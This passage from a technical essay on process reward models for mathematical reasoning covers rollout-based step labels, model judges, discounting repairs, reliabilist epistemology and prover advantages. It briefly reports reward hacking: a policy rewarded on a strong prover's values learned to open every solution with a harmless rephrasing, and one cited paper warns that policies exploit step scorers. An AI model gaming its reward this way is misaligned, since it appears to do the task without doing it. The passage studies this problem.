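Completers may agree for reasons that have little to do with the step, and this is harder to rule out where nobody has labelled the steps. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of agreement to questions about genes. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a given cell type will change the activity of another. Laboratory experiments supply the answers, but no expert had checked the model's reasoning, which ran to more than 4.2 million steps.

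Each step got six labels. Three came from rollouts by Qwen3 completers of different sizes, where a step counted as good if its success rate over eight continuations passed one half. The other three came from a larger Qwen3 model that judged the step directly under three different prompts. The majority decided the final label. Chan and colleagues measured agreement as 1 minus the variance of the six labels, so a unanimous step scores 1 and an even split scores 0.75. They also averaged this score over the 20 steps most similar to each step to find regions of reasoning where the labels were generally consistent.

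They then trained reward models on different groups of steps and tested them on a type of cell that was missing from the training data. About 62% of the steps had high agreement both in their own labels and in those of similar steps. Models trained on these steps alone scored about 64%, almost the same as models trained on everything. Adding steps whose own labels conflicted but whose neighbours had consistent labels raised the score further.

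On a different task, about genetic variants and disease, the results depended on how similarity was measured. With one measure, a model trained only on the steps with the least agreement chose the right answer 85.2% of the time, and one trained only on the steps with the most agreement did so 79.0% of the time. With another measure, the low-agreement model scored 80.3% and the high-agreement model 82.4%. The tests used a few hundred questions at most, so any single figure is weak evidence. Still, Chan and colleagues suggest that some disputed steps are hard rather than wrong. The shortcut is such a step, and a filter that required agreement would often remove it.

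Their six labels are also not fully independent, because all of them come from one family of models and half come from a single model. In Wang and colleagues' pairs, a second completer of similar ability added little. The questions also have only two possible answers, which makes it easier for completers to agree regardless of the reasoning. If all three completers always answer "no", every step gets three positive labels when "no" is right and three negative labels when it is wrong. The labels then agree perfectly but contain no information about the steps.

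Chan and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that training can correct weak labels. The argument assumes that the reliability score they derive from agreement equals the probability that the majority label is right, and that nearby steps share the same true label. They acknowledge that errors in the first assumption weaken the guarantee, but they had no expert labels with which to test that assumption.

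### Agreement and independence

Agreement among completers shows that a label doesn't vary within the group researchers tried, but not that the label describes something independent of completers. Similarly, a mushroom that poisons every mammal tested is dangerous, but its being poisonous is still a fact about what it does to mammals.

Whether a step is correct does not depend on the completers, and it could explain why they agree. There is some evidence for this in mathematics, where Wang and colleagues found that the shared labels matched human labels about 94% of the time. Agreement alone does not show this, since the two strong completers agreed on about 96% of steps but their shared labels were right only 85.6% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence when the completers would have agreed even if the label were wrong, for example because they learned from similar text, use the same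 wrong answer key or can all repair the same mistake. Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement from using more than two completers, so adding more may not remove the remaining errors.

Comparing success rates from a weak and a strong completer can also fail, in principle, to distinguish a true step from a false one. The shortcut has a success rate of 0.10 with the weak completer and 0.95 with the strong one. The false claim has nearly the same rates, 0.05 and 0.90, although the strong completer uses the shortcut and rejects the false claim. Separating the two would require reading the continuations, examining the step itself, or using a completer that has the strong one's knowledge but builds on every earlier line without checking it.

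Even if weak and strong completers agree perfectly about a true step, their agreement doesn't show that a reliable process produced it. Suppose a solution to the prime-factor problem opens with a lucky guess that the answer is 97. Completers that accept the guess will all give it a high score, although guesswork doesn't justify a belief on Goldman's theory. Nor does their agreement meet Olsson's looser requirement that all the candidate types give the same verdict, because the candidates must be types of the process that formed the belief, and the completers only continue from the guess.

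## Checking success rates against direct judgments of the step

When a step is a lucky guess, completers that build on it all give it a high score, but anyone who reads the step can see that nothing supports it. Many researchers therefore treat direct judgments of a step, by a person or a model, as the standard that sampled labels should meet. Bin Xie and colleagues give the main reason in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where they argue that a step's correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and "should be invariant to policy choice". Success rates vary with the policy, so on this view they are at best a noisy sign of correctness.

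It is hard to deny that a step's correctness does not depend on the completer. For example, 17 is not a factor of 2019^8 + 1, whichever completer continues from the claim that it is. Reliabilists can accept this, because their theory makes justification, not truth, depend on the process that produced a belief. If rollouts disagree with direct judgments of a step, they are a poor measure of its correctness, but they may still measure the reliability of some process.

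"Correct" also needs a definition for steps that come after a mistake. Maya's third step, 6 ÷ 2 = 3, follows from her second but gives the wrong amount. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also object that a rollout score reflects later success instead of the step's own correctness. They avoid having to define correctness after a mistake by labelling every prefix that contains an error as incorrect, so the position of the first error determines all the labels.

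### Judging a step and predicting success

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team distinguishes a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. A perfect reward model should give the shortcut in the prime-factor problem a 1, while a perfect value model should give it 0.10 with the weak completer. The false claim should get 0 from the reward model and 0.90 from the value model with the strong completer. The team objects to calling a model trained on rollout labels a reward model, because that training produces a value model.

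The distinction affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that every step is correct. Predictions of success shouldn't be multiplied this way. Suppose the success rate is 0.8 after each of three steps because one hard calculation still lies ahead. The chance of a right answer is 0.8, but the product is 0.51 because multiplying counts the same risk three times. The prediction after the last step already takes the whole solution into account.

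The Qwen team found that reward models trained on rollout labels chose better answers when only the last step's score was used, whereas those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores. This suggests that models learn different things from the two kinds of label. But three public models trained on rollout labels did no better with the last score, which gave average accuracies of 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1%, compared with 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9% for the product.

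### Finding errors and choosing answers

The team compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. Rollouts and a model judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from about 264,000 samples in PRM800K. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a problem and a solution split into paragraphs, but no reference answer. It was instructed to check each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error.

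The team tested the reward models on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. The ProcessBench score is F1, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. In best-of-8 selection, the model picks one of eight solutions to each problem and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

| Source of training labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best of 8, average accuracy |
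|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The ranking on one test is the reverse of the ranking on the other.

Rollout labels fell behind mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K's school problems they gave the best F1, 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On OlympiadBench they gave the worst, 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for the judge's. There the model trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. As in *SCAN*, training on rollout labels seems to make a model distrust difficult reasoning. A separate experiment raised the number of successes out of eight that a step needed to count as correct, and both test scores fell as the requirement rose.

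Jia and colleagues found that a reward model can do better without rollout labels. They took the solutions from *Math-Shepherd*, discarded the step labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. Their model gives each prefix t a probability p_t that it contains an error, then combines these into one prediction for the solution:

prediction = Σ w_t · p_t, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t/α)

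The setting α controls how strongly the most suspect prefixes dominate. Training adjusts the prediction towards the recorded outcome, so the model must infer which prefixes are at fault. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a model trained on rollout labels from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Jia and colleagues chose α using part of ProcessBench, which may have raised the score slightly. They acknowledge that their method still performs worse than training on human labels.

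The Qwen team attributes the opposite ranking in best-of-8 selection to models often reaching right answers through faulty steps. When people checked a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that had right answers, they found errors in a substantial share, especially on harder problems. A reward model that detects these errors will score the solutions lower and may pass over a right answer, whereas one that predicts success will choose them and get credit for the right answer. On 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, averaged over four problem sets, compared with 3.8% for one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels.

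The explanation is plausible, but the best and worst averages differ by only one percentage point, and about two-thirds of that difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. None of the three models did better than a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger and are better evidence about the labels.

### Keeping solutions on which the judge and rollouts agree

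The Qwen team next combined the two automatic sources by keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on them was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

This filter is similar to the one that keeps labels when a weak and a strong completer agree, but a judge and a completer should be less likely to make the same mistakes. A judge may accept a bad step because it reads well, while a completer may fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is hard.

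On a larger scale, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on them scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the judge's 61.2. The model therefore did more than reproduce the judge's verdicts, although the extra data and a base model specialised in mathematics may explain part of the improvement. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, which supports the team's preference for them.

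In the prime-factor problem, a perfect judge would accept the shortcut and the casework and reject the false claim. With the strong completer, all three would almost certainly get positive hard labels. The filter would then discard the solution that opens with the false claim, so the reward model would never learn from that mistake. Rollouts help only because the judge makes mistakes, since if it were always right, they could only remove good data.

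### Discounting successes that repair the step

Xie and colleagues have the judge read the continuations instead of the step. They first compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set. F1 here has its more usual meaning, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that belong in the class) and recall (the share of steps in the class that are flagged). The last two columns show the results after a 7-billion-parameter judge discounted repairs.

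| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, repairs discounted | F1, repairs discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 0.698 | 66.9% | 0.731 |
| Math, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 0.650 | 69.1% | 0.717 |
| Math, 7B, base | 64.6% | 0.674 | 67.2% | 0.726 |
| Math, 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 0.671 | 69.3% | 0.729 |
| General, 7B | 61.0% | 0.521 | 68.2% | 0.685 |
| General, 14B | 61.0% | 0.551 | 67.8% | 0.687 |
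| General, 32B | 63.1% | 0.549 | 66.7% | 0.680 |

A larger general model didn't produce much better labels. The 32-billion-parameter model had a lower F1 than the smallest mathematics model, which is about a twentieth of its size. Xie and colleagues attribute this to two familiar errors: rollouts that fail after correct steps and rollouts that repair incorrect ones.

Their rule deals with the repairs. For every continuation that reaches the right answer, the judge decides whether a later line explicitly revises or negates the step being scored. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the notation used earlier, the adjusted value is

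V_adj(x, h) = Σ π(c | x, h) · correct(c) · (1 − repair(c))

where repair(c) is 1 if the continuation c revises the last step of h and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that 95 of the strong completer's 100 continuations reject the claim about 17, and that 90 of these reach 97. All 90 successes are repairs, so the claim's score falls from 0.90 to 0. The shortcut keeps its 0.95 if the completer builds on it. Reading the continuations thus separates two steps that the success rates alone could not.

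The 7-billion-parameter judge raised F1 by between 3.3 and 16.4 points. It also narrowed the range of F1 scores across completers, from 0.52 to 0.70 without the judge to 0.68 to 0.73 with it. This supports the diagnosis that repairs caused much of the variation between completers. A 14-billion-parameter judge gave equal or slightly higher accuracy for every completer but a lower F1 for three of them.

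The judge also makes mistakes. The rule can only change a label from correct to incorrect, so F1 could rise this much only if it measures success at finding incorrect steps or averages over both classes. In the first case, the table implies that the judge changed about 20 of every 100 labels for the general 7B completer, around 13 of them correctly and 6 incorrectly.

The cleaner labels also produced better reward models. Using 128,000 solutions, Xie and colleagues raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. In one of their examples, a solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and wrongly treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. The reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on adjusted labels scored it 42.6.

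Discounting repairs does not fix the label on a correct step when the completer fails to reach the right answer from it. To fix such labels, Xie and colleagues retrained the reward model several times, each time replacing any label that differed greatly from the model's prediction. This raised F1 to 57.4. Discounting repairs also misses continuations that ignore a mistake. A completer that has memorised Maya's answer can write "4 dollars" after the faulty subtraction, and the judge will find no line that revises the subtraction.

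### Whether the judge brings in another standard

Engineers who only want better training data can use any judge that helps. Filtering with a judge is harder to defend for someone who claims that a high success rate after filtering makes a step justified. Conee and Feldman require the relevant process to be "specified in non-epistemic terms", but a judge's verdict may already depend on the standard that reliability was supposed to explain.

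The Qwen team uses a prompt to have a judge check whether each paragraph is "logically and mathematically valid". If "valid" means that the earlier lines support the step, the judge is assessing the evidence for it, and the filter breaks the requirement. If "valid" only means "true", the filter uses a term Goldman allowed, but it sorts steps into one class where all are true and another where none are, which is the collapse that Dutant and Olsson found in Beebe's rule. On either reading, the explanation comes from the judge's verdict, and the success rate adds nothing to it.

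A better defence of the repair rule is that a judge can tell that a later line contradicts an earlier one without deciding which is right, just as a listener can tell that a witness has changed her story. The rule then makes a procedural distinction between continuations that build on a step and those that reject it. It also removes the successes behind the trade-off objection, in which a false step looks good because the completer later corrects it.

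A reliabilist should still change the repair rule, because it counts a successful continuation against the step even when the completer was wrong to reject the step. Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations use the shortcut and 87 of them succeed. The other 10 wrongly reject the shortcut and test every prime instead, and 8 of these succeed. The ordinary success rate is 0.95, and the repair rule lowers it to 0.87. If the aim is to measure reasoning that builds on the step, we should leave out all 10 rejections, which gives 87/90, or about 0.97. This version gives no rate when a completer always rejects a false claim, because there are no continuations left to count.

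### Bishop's challenge and Conee's answer

A defender of success rates can reply that direct judgment also depends on reliability, since we trust a judge's verdict because judges of some type are usually right about steps of some type. Bishop (2009) makes a general argument along these lines in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*.

In his main example, Sandra is a doctor who must decide whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple rule that she knows to be more accurate than doctors:

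- If his lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was not above 91, he is at high risk.
- If it was above 91 and he is not over 62.5 years old, he is at low risk.
- If it was above 91 and he is older, he is at high risk only if he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm.

The rule classifies Sam as low risk, and Sandra believes it. Her belief seems justified because she knows the rule is reliable and that she used it. Even an internalist, who thinks justification depends on the believer's own mental states, will probably agree. But Sandra's reasoning also belongs to many other types, some unreliable, so the internalist has to explain why this rule's success rate is the one that matters.

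Sandra's choice of the rule isn't enough. Bishop imagines Paula, who balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by pointing out that the beliefs she forms between noon and five are nearly always true. With 3,000 correct sums and 20 optimistic beliefs, she would be right more than 99% of the time. Like Sandra, she chose her type deliberately and can argue that most beliefs of this type are true, so this one probably is. Yet her beliefs about the future are plainly unjustified.

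An internalist might answer that Sam's age and blood pressure justify Sandra's belief regardless of the rule's record. Bishop replies with a case without such direct evidence. Someone who knows almost nothing about Lincoln can be justified in believing that he was the sixteenth president because a source with an excellent record on American history says so.

The internalist could also propose a basic principle that approves Sandra's rule and rejects Paula's. Bishop points out that nobody has stated such a principle and that reliabilists could borrow it if someone did. He imagines Andres, who naturally reasons as Sandra's rule prescribes without knowing that he does. Whatever makes the rule the relevant type for Sandra would make it the relevant type for him. Bishop concludes that all plausible theories of justification "sink or swim together".

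Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that some theories, such as evidentialism, can account for the justified beliefs in Bishop's examples without solving anything like the generality problem. An evidentialist might say that Sandra's total evidence supports her conclusion and that Paula's does not. Paula knows that doing sums is very different from daydreaming, so her success at sums gives her almost no evidence about her hopes. On this account, a success rate is one piece of evidence among others, and nobody has to pick out the type that determines justification.

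This seems a good answer to the demand for a single relevant type. But evidence can include several different success rates, as the records of model judges do, and an evidentialist still has to say how strongly such evidence supports a belief.

### How reliable the judges are

The Qwen team ran several models as judges on ProcessBench, and Jia and colleagues list results for smaller ones. All the models are from 2024, so newer judges may well do better.

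| Judge | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 65.8 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The reference class problem also applies when a model judges a step directly instead of completing the solution from it. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct finds no error in a competition solution. It located the first error in 62.8% of faulty GSM8K solutions but only 36.6% of faulty Omni-MATH ones, so its average record would make the verdict seem more reliable than it is. The Omni-MATH figure would be a better guide, and a figure for number theory problems with large powers would be better still, if anyone had collected one.

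Skill at mathematics is also a poor guide to skill at judging. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics model did much worse as a judge than the general model of the same size, although the mathematics models were the better completers in Xie and colleagues' comparison. Performance also depends on what the model is asked to detect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 32.6 at finding errors, yet Xie and colleagues got better labels by using it to detect repairs. Noticing that a later line rejects an earlier one is presumably easier than noticing that the earlier line is wrong.

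So Bishop is right at least about practice, because anyone who relies on a judge needs some idea of its success rate on a suitable class. But this doesn't make the Qwen filter an adequate account of justification. A judge's record gives a researcher reason to trust its verdict on Maya's subtraction, but the subtraction is wrong because 20 − 12 is 8, regardless of that record.

### What human labels can settle

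Human labels come from people with particular training who followed particular instructions on particular kinds of problem. PRM800K's labels, for example, cover problems from MATH. If the same people labelled research mathematics, they would probably make more mistakes, so their accuracy on MATH would be the wrong figure to use. The instructions also matter, as PRM800K's neutral category showed.

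Mistakes by the annotators are unlikely to explain why sampled labels do badly. Let a be the true accuracy of the sampled labels and h that of the human ones. If their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

agreement = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

The best completers in Xie and colleagues' comparison agreed with people on 66.5% of steps before the judge discounted repairs. The completers' true accuracy would be about 68% if the human labels were 95% accurate, or about 71% if they were 90% accurate. If the same steps tend to mislead both people and completers, the true accuracy could be lower than the measured agreement.

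Human labels also have the advantage that people can check a step directly, whatever their general record. They can redo a subtraction, divide by 17 again or ask a colleague to check a proof. On simple steps every competent method gives the same result, so it hardly matters which type of annotator one has in mind. On hard steps competent people may disagree, and then the choice of annotator affects the label much as the choice of completer affects a success rate.

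Even a perfect human label cannot answer the reliabilist's question, because it applies to the text and not to how the writer arrived at it. If Maya's solution had said that the change was 8 dollars, the step would have been correct whether the model calculated the figure or guessed it. But direct judgments can help measure the process that produced a step. The backward-looking measurement, which resamples the step itself, requires a verdict on every sample, and a judge that takes little effort to run and has a known error rate makes that practical.

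## Choosing the sampling policy for its usefulness in training

Someone who scores Maya's subtraction usually wants to improve a model. That aim may determine which completer to use, even if nothing about the step itself does. On this view, the right class of continuations depends on the purpose of the scoring. Some epistemologists have answered the generality problem similarly, by letting the relevant type of process depend on who is asking and why.

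### Types that depend on the context

In 1995 Mark Heller argued that people have no trouble calling particular events reliable, although each event belongs to many types. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) retells his example of a car that almost always starts when he turns the key. This morning's start belongs to several types, such as starts in normal conditions and starts in the morning, but nobody needs a general rule about types to tell this car from one that often fails. Heller thinks it is unreasonable to demand such a rule from reliabilists.

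Conee and Feldman agree that what counts as "reliable" varies with context, since people demand a higher success rate when the stakes are higher. But a stricter standard doesn't determine which success rate has to meet it. They also agree that a conversation sometimes makes clear which type of process is meant. For example, suppose Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, his listeners know which type he means.

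Most remarks about knowledge don't come with such a list. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may not be thinking about any process, but what he says is still true. He may also have the wrong process in mind. In another of Conee and Feldman's cases, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light and says that her belief is unjustified. But she knows what bird it is because she recognised its song, a possibility Jones hadn't considered. Her justification depends on the process she used, whatever Jones was thinking of.

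Frederick Schmitt also denied that reliabilists need a general rule. He proposed five constraints on relevant types, such as that they be salient and belong to everyday psychology, and he weighted them differently in different cases. Conee and Feldman replied that anyone free to change the weights could get the right verdicts from factors that have nothing to do with justification, such as how far the belief's cause is from the centre of the earth.

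*Reliabilism and Relativism* tries to keep Heller's idea while avoiding the birdsong case. It proposes that the relevant type is the one that best explains the belief, given the purpose of the person evaluating it. Suppose an impatient driver crashes at a busy roundabout where many others have crashed. For a jury deciding who was responsible, the best explanation is the driver's recklessness, but for an official trying to improve the city's transport, it is the traffic. Recklessness is the best explanation for the jury's purpose even if nobody tells the jurors about it, so the answer depends on what they need rather than what they believe. The drawback is that the same belief can be justified relative to one purpose and unjustified relative to another.

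Ernest Sosa made a similar suggestion, that the relevant types are those about which a community can usefully generalise. Conee and Feldman reply that several types may be useful, and their objection also applies here. Training a model tests the idea better than most everyday purposes do, because researchers can try different completers and measure which one improves the model most.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

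Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) made the most developed attempt to choose a completer this way in *Rewarding Progress*. They asked what a step's reward should measure if its only purpose is to help a policy reach more correct answers. They rejected the usual view that it should measure whether the step is correct or relevant, because a policy may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps before finding an answer. At the time, rewards from automatically labelled steps had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewards for final answers.

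They proposed rewarding progress, measured by a step's advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it, under the same completer. The advantage separates what a step contributes from how promising the solution already was. Suppose a search program is comparing two unfinished solutions. A new step lowers the first solution's success rate from 0.60 to 0.55, and a new step raises the second's from 0.20 to 0.40. A program that ranks by value keeps the first solution, although its latest step did harm. Ranking by advantage would put the second solution's step ahead, at +0.20 against −0.05.

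Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage under a different policy from the one in training. They call this other policy the prover. If π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, the reward for a step is

reward = V_π(after) + α · A_μ, where A_μ = V_μ(after) − V_μ(before)

The first term keeps training directed at correct answers from π, and α sets how much the prover's opinion counts.

Using π as its own prover would add nothing. The reward would then be (1 + α) · V_π(after) − α · V_π(before). The value before the step is the same whichever step π writes next, and adding the same amount to the reward of every possible step can't make any of them more likely, because their probabilities must still sum to 1. In symbols, for any constant c,

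Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · c = c · ∇Σ π(a) = c · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the possible next steps a, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. What remains is the ordinary update for final answers multiplied by 1 + α, which is like using a larger learning rate.

This result concerns the average update with exact values. Real updates are noisy, and using a policy's own advantages can reduce the noise. VinePPO, which estimates these advantages from rollouts, has needed fewer rounds of training than methods that reward only the final answer. Less noise may also explain the improvement that *ProcessThinker* reported from scoring steps with the model being trained.

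### Why strong provers can fail

The no-distinction problem also affects training. If a prover always succeeds or always fails, its value never changes from one step to the next, so every advantage is 0 and the prover contributes nothing.

Setlur and colleagues first showed this with a toy task. A small network had to write ten tokens that included a hidden sequence of five, and it received a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. With a prover of medium strength, the network reached perfect accuracy after 350 rounds of training, while rewarding only complete sequences was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong didn't help. The weak ones couldn't finish the sequence even when the network had part of it right, and the strong ones finished it about equally often whatever the network had already written.

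A strong prover can harm training if researchers reward its values instead of its advantages. When Setlur and colleagues did this, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a 25-member club could form, it restated the question, found the right formula and then miscalculated. Restating a question is harmless, so a strong prover still succeeds afterwards and the step gets a high reward. The step's advantage is about 0, because the prover would have succeeded about as often without it.

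Rewarding values and rewarding advantages would have the same effect if training used exact values for every possible step, as explained above. But training samples only a few steps at a time, and a reward that is always positive reinforces whichever steps are sampled. The policy converged on rephrasing before it found anything better.

### The theorem on complementary provers

Setlur and colleagues describe a good prover as complementary to the policy. It should separate the steps that the policy writes, without ranking them in the opposite order from the policy's own success rates. Their theorem puts a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one small update. Leaving out constants, the bound is

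guaranteed improvement ∝ Var(A_μ) + E[A_μ · A_π]

Both terms are averages over prefixes and the steps π would write. Var(A_μ) is the variance of the prover's advantages, which is large when the prover succeeds after some steps and fails after others. The other term is positive when the prover and policy favour the same steps and negative when they favour opposite ones. The formula doesn't include the prover's strength, so a weak prover could improve a stronger policy. The policy also doesn't copy the prover's solutions, so the prover's ability doesn't limit what the policy can learn.

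The informal idea is sensible, but the proof doesn't establish the bound. One line reverses the sign of a difference between the new policy and the old one, and the variance term depends on that reversal. (The last lines also print a minus sign before the other term, where the explanation calls for a plus.) One can calculate the effect of a small update directly. It raises the probability of each step roughly in proportion to A_π + A_μ, and a more probable step improves the policy's success rate in proportion to A_π. Therefore

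immediate improvement ∝ E[A_π²] + E[A_μ · A_π]

The first term is the improvement from rewarding final answers alone, so the prover's immediate contribution is only the agreement term, no matter how well the prover separates the steps.

The two formulas can give opposite answers. Suppose the strong completer is being trained on the prime-factor problem, with the weak completer as the prover, and writes the shortcut, the casework and the false claim equally often. The variance of the weak completer's values is 0.024, compared with 0.012 for the strong completer's, but the two completers rank the steps very differently, so the agreement term is −0.016. The theorem's formula predicts an improvement of 0.024 − 0.016 = 0.008, while the direct calculation gives 0.012 − 0.016 = −0.004, a loss. With α and the learning rate both set to 1, one update at this first step would make the casework more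 likely, and the strong completer's average success rate would fall from 85.0% to 84.6% if its later steps stayed the same.

A prover that separates steps well could still help over many updates by getting the policy to try steps from which it later learns to succeed. Setlur and colleagues attribute their experimental results mainly to this kind of exploration. Those results don't depend on the proof.

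### Taking the best of several attempts

A simple prover lets the policy try K times and keeps the best attempt. If the selection always finds a correct attempt when one exists, the step value under this best-of-K prover equals the expected hard label from K continuations, 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the policy's success rate from the step. A hard label from four continuations is thus a single observation of whether a best-of-4 prover succeeds. Setlur and colleagues applied the formula to predicted values of q, so they didn't need to sample from the prover separately.

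Raising K raises every value, but its effect on the differences between them is less uniform. The table uses the weak completer's success rates and assumes it writes the three steps equally often.

| Prover | Shortcut | Casework | False claim | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
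| Best of 32 | 0.97 | >0.99 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The values are furthest apart at best of 4 and close together again at best of 32. The agreement term follows the same pattern (0.024, 0.037, 0.045 and 0.010), so best of 4 ranks first among these provers under both formulas. A policy that rarely succeeds needs a larger K to spread its values out, but a larger K can erase the differences between the values of a policy that usually succeeds.

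A best-of-K prover made from a policy always ranks the steps after a given prefix in the same order as the policy does, so it can't contradict that ranking or correct it. For example, the weak completer undervalues the shortcut because it can't use the fact about 16, and a best-of-K version of it still rates the shortcut far below the casework.

### Results with Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues tested their method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, after training them further on MATH. For each policy, they used more than 300,000 labelled prefixes, with 20 continuations per prefix, to train reward models to predict the provers' values.

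One set of experiments tested search without further training of the policy. The program sampled three next steps for each of a fixed number of unfinished solutions, then kept the highest-scoring results. With a best-of-4 prover, this search was over 8% more accurate than writing whole solutions and choosing one with a model that scores only complete answers. For the 2B policy, the best-of-4 prover did better than both the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers at every search size tested.

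Setlur and colleagues also used the three models as provers for one another. The 9B prover was best for the 2B policy, and the 27B prover was best for the 9B policy. But for the 27B policy, the 9B prover worked better than the 27B prover. This is good evidence that the most capable completer isn't always the most useful, though it comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

The reinforcement learning experiments used 2B and 9B policies, with the original 2B and 9B models as candidate provers. Adding the prover's advantages to the reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding final answers alone, and the 2B policy matched the accuracy of final-answer rewards with about a sixth of the training. The 2B prover worked better for both policies, although each policy soon became stronger than its prover. The policies also solved some hard problems that the original model had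 failed to solve in 256 attempts.

The best prover for the 2B policy was the 9B model in search and the 2B model in reinforcement learning. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the policy had some extra training on correct solutions before reinforcement learning began. But they suggest that even "useful to this policy" may be too vague a criterion for selecting a completer, and that it must also specify how the policy will use the score. Setlur and colleagues also left open how to choose a good prover as the policy changes during training.

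### Tests since 2024

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried the method on a task that the policy never solved. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, received a list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each and had to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Since it never found a correct path, rewards for final answers gave it nothing to learn from. On a much smaller network, where it initially succeeded about 20% of the time, every method they tested worked.

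Prakash and Buvanesh made two provers by taking the best of four attempts from models that already solved about 65% and 85% of the large networks. Early in training, these provers gave non-zero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps. Yet the policy never solved a test problem, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They think the provers were poorly aligned with the policy.

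That may be right, but the provers may also have been too strong. If a model solves every network with probability 0.65, the best of four attempts succeeds 98.5% of the time, and with probability 0.85, more than 99.9% of the time. Many of the non-zero advantages could then have been small. The direct calculation also suggests that if a policy always fails, no prover can raise its success rate in a single update, because its advantage is 0 for every step and so both terms of the immediate improvement are 0. Training with the prover would have to move the policy gradually toward prefixes from which it could succeed.

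Adding easier problems did solve the task. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes, the policy learned to handle the large networks from final-answer rewards alone. Adding two-branch networks did not work, because the policy learned to explore only two branches and then guess. These results come from one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own version of the prover method because no official code was available.

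Recent papers still report problems with both final-answer training and step scoring. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) says that training on final answers stalls when no sampled solution is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to score steps can be biased and that policies can learn to exploit them. It tries to add step scores without losing the reliability of checking final answers.

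Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compared prover advantages with a method that needs no rollouts. It looks at the probability a model gives to the correct answer before and after reading a step, and does the same for several wrong answers. The step's score is

score = change in log p(correct answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

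A step scores well if it moves the model towards the correct answer and away from plausible mistakes. Lee and colleagues labelled 80,000 solutions with each method and trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels. The merged method in the table uses rollouts to score the first step, where the new score was noisy, and uses the new score for later steps.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | Labelling time |
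|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates from rollouts | 27.7 | 38.8 | 1.00 |
| Success rates plus prover advantages | 36.6 | 49.6 | 1.17 |
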